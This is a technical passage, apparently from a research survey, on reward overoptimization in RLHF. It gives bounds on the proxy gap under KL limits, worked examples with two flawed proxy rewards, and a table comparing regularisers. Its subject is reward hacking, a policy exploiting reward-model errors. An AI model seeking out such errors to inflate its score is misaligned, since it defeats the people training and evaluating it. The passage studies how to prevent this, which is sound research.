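Both sides of the dispute make assumptions about how errors vary with distance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, September 2026) sets out a framework that separates how far a policy can move from how large an error it can find at that distance. The proxy gap is the policy's average proxy reward minus its average true reward. If the gap at a KL divergence of d is at most ε(d), and ε never decreases as d grows, then a policy confined to a divergence of at most D has a gap of at most ε(D). This is only an upper limit, so a policy that moves further can still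 have a smaller gap.

Wahi gives an example with three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. All have a true reward of 0, but the proxy scores the second response 1 and the others 0, so the gap between expected proxy reward and expected true reward is 0.33 under the reference policy. A policy with probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has a KL divergence of 0.28 nats from the reference and a gap of 0.15. A policy with probabilities of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 has a divergence of only 0.013 nats, but its gap is 0.40.

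There is also a bound that doesn't assume errors grow with distance. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, moving d nats from the reference changes the gap by at most

M √(d/2).

At 0.02 nats, the gap can change by at most a tenth of M. At 2 nats the bound reaches M, and the gap can never change by more than M, so the bound is useless for the policies in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which peaked at 27 to 45 nats. At such distances, the case for a KL limit depends on how the particular reward model's errors are distributed.

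A second example shows how much this matters. It has five responses and two possible proxy rewards.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the rare responses d and e. As β falls, the best policy's average true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67, then drops to 0.40 at β = 0.05, so the KL penalty works well here if β is chosen well.

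Proxy B overrates a, the most common response, and the true reward falls as soon as optimization begins. A policy that always gives a earns no true reward and is only 0.69 nats from the reference, while one that always gives c, the best response, is 1.83 nats away. So any KL limit loose enough to allow the best policy also allows the worst one. Pessimism about unfamiliar responses wouldn't help either, because a is the most familiar response. Correcting proxy B requires new information about a, such as better labels.

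Wahi also proves that, for a fixed reward, narrowing the set of allowed policies never increases the largest gap within it. But the narrower set may exclude the policies with the highest true reward. Changing the reward may increase the gap, because it can introduce errors as well as correct them.

### The limits compared

The table lists what each limit does to the maximum of the reward and to the optimizer's chances of reaching it.

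| Limit | Height of the maximum | Location of the maximum | Reachability | Assumption needed | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Usually lower | Can move either way | Acts like a stronger KL penalty, unless training rescales the scores | Heavily shrunk features are the unreliable ones | A rising line still peaks at the edge |
| Ceiling or sigmoid on the score | Capped | A ceiling creates ties; a sigmoid changes nothing | Little to gain from extreme responses | Scores are reliable up to the cap | GRPO's rescaling restores much of the incentive |
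| Lipschitz or input-gradient limit | Capped in proportion to distance | Often still at the edge | Smaller gains from distant responses | The distance measure reflects quality | A tight limit can remove the downturn and raise the maximum |
| Pessimistic training | Lower where training searches | Closer to the data | Distant responses become less attractive | Training finds the errors that the later optimizer would find | It can block better responses and miss errors elsewhere |
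| Ensemble minimum or variance deduction | Lower where the models disagree | Moves only if disagreement is large enough | Exploits of a single model become less attractive | The models make different errors | All the models can share an error |
| KL penalty | Unchanged | Unchanged | Limits the average log density ratio | The reward is reliable near the reference, and its scores are bounded | Heavy tails, and errors in common responses |
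| Chi-squared penalty | Unchanged | Unchanged | Limits the average density ratio | The reward is accurate on the reference policy's responses | It gives up most of the gain from rare good responses |
| Support constraint | Unchanged | Unchanged | Excludes unsupported tokens | The reward is accurate on supported responses | Familiar tokens can form unfamiliar responses |
| Early stopping | Unchanged | Unchanged | Ends the search before the maximum | Developers can detect when quality starts to fall | Evaluations can share the proxy's errors |
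| Penalty on the policy's gradient | Unchanged | Unchanged | Slows or blocks the climb to narrow peaks | Errors are steep and narrow | Steady slopes, and flat regions of wrong responses |
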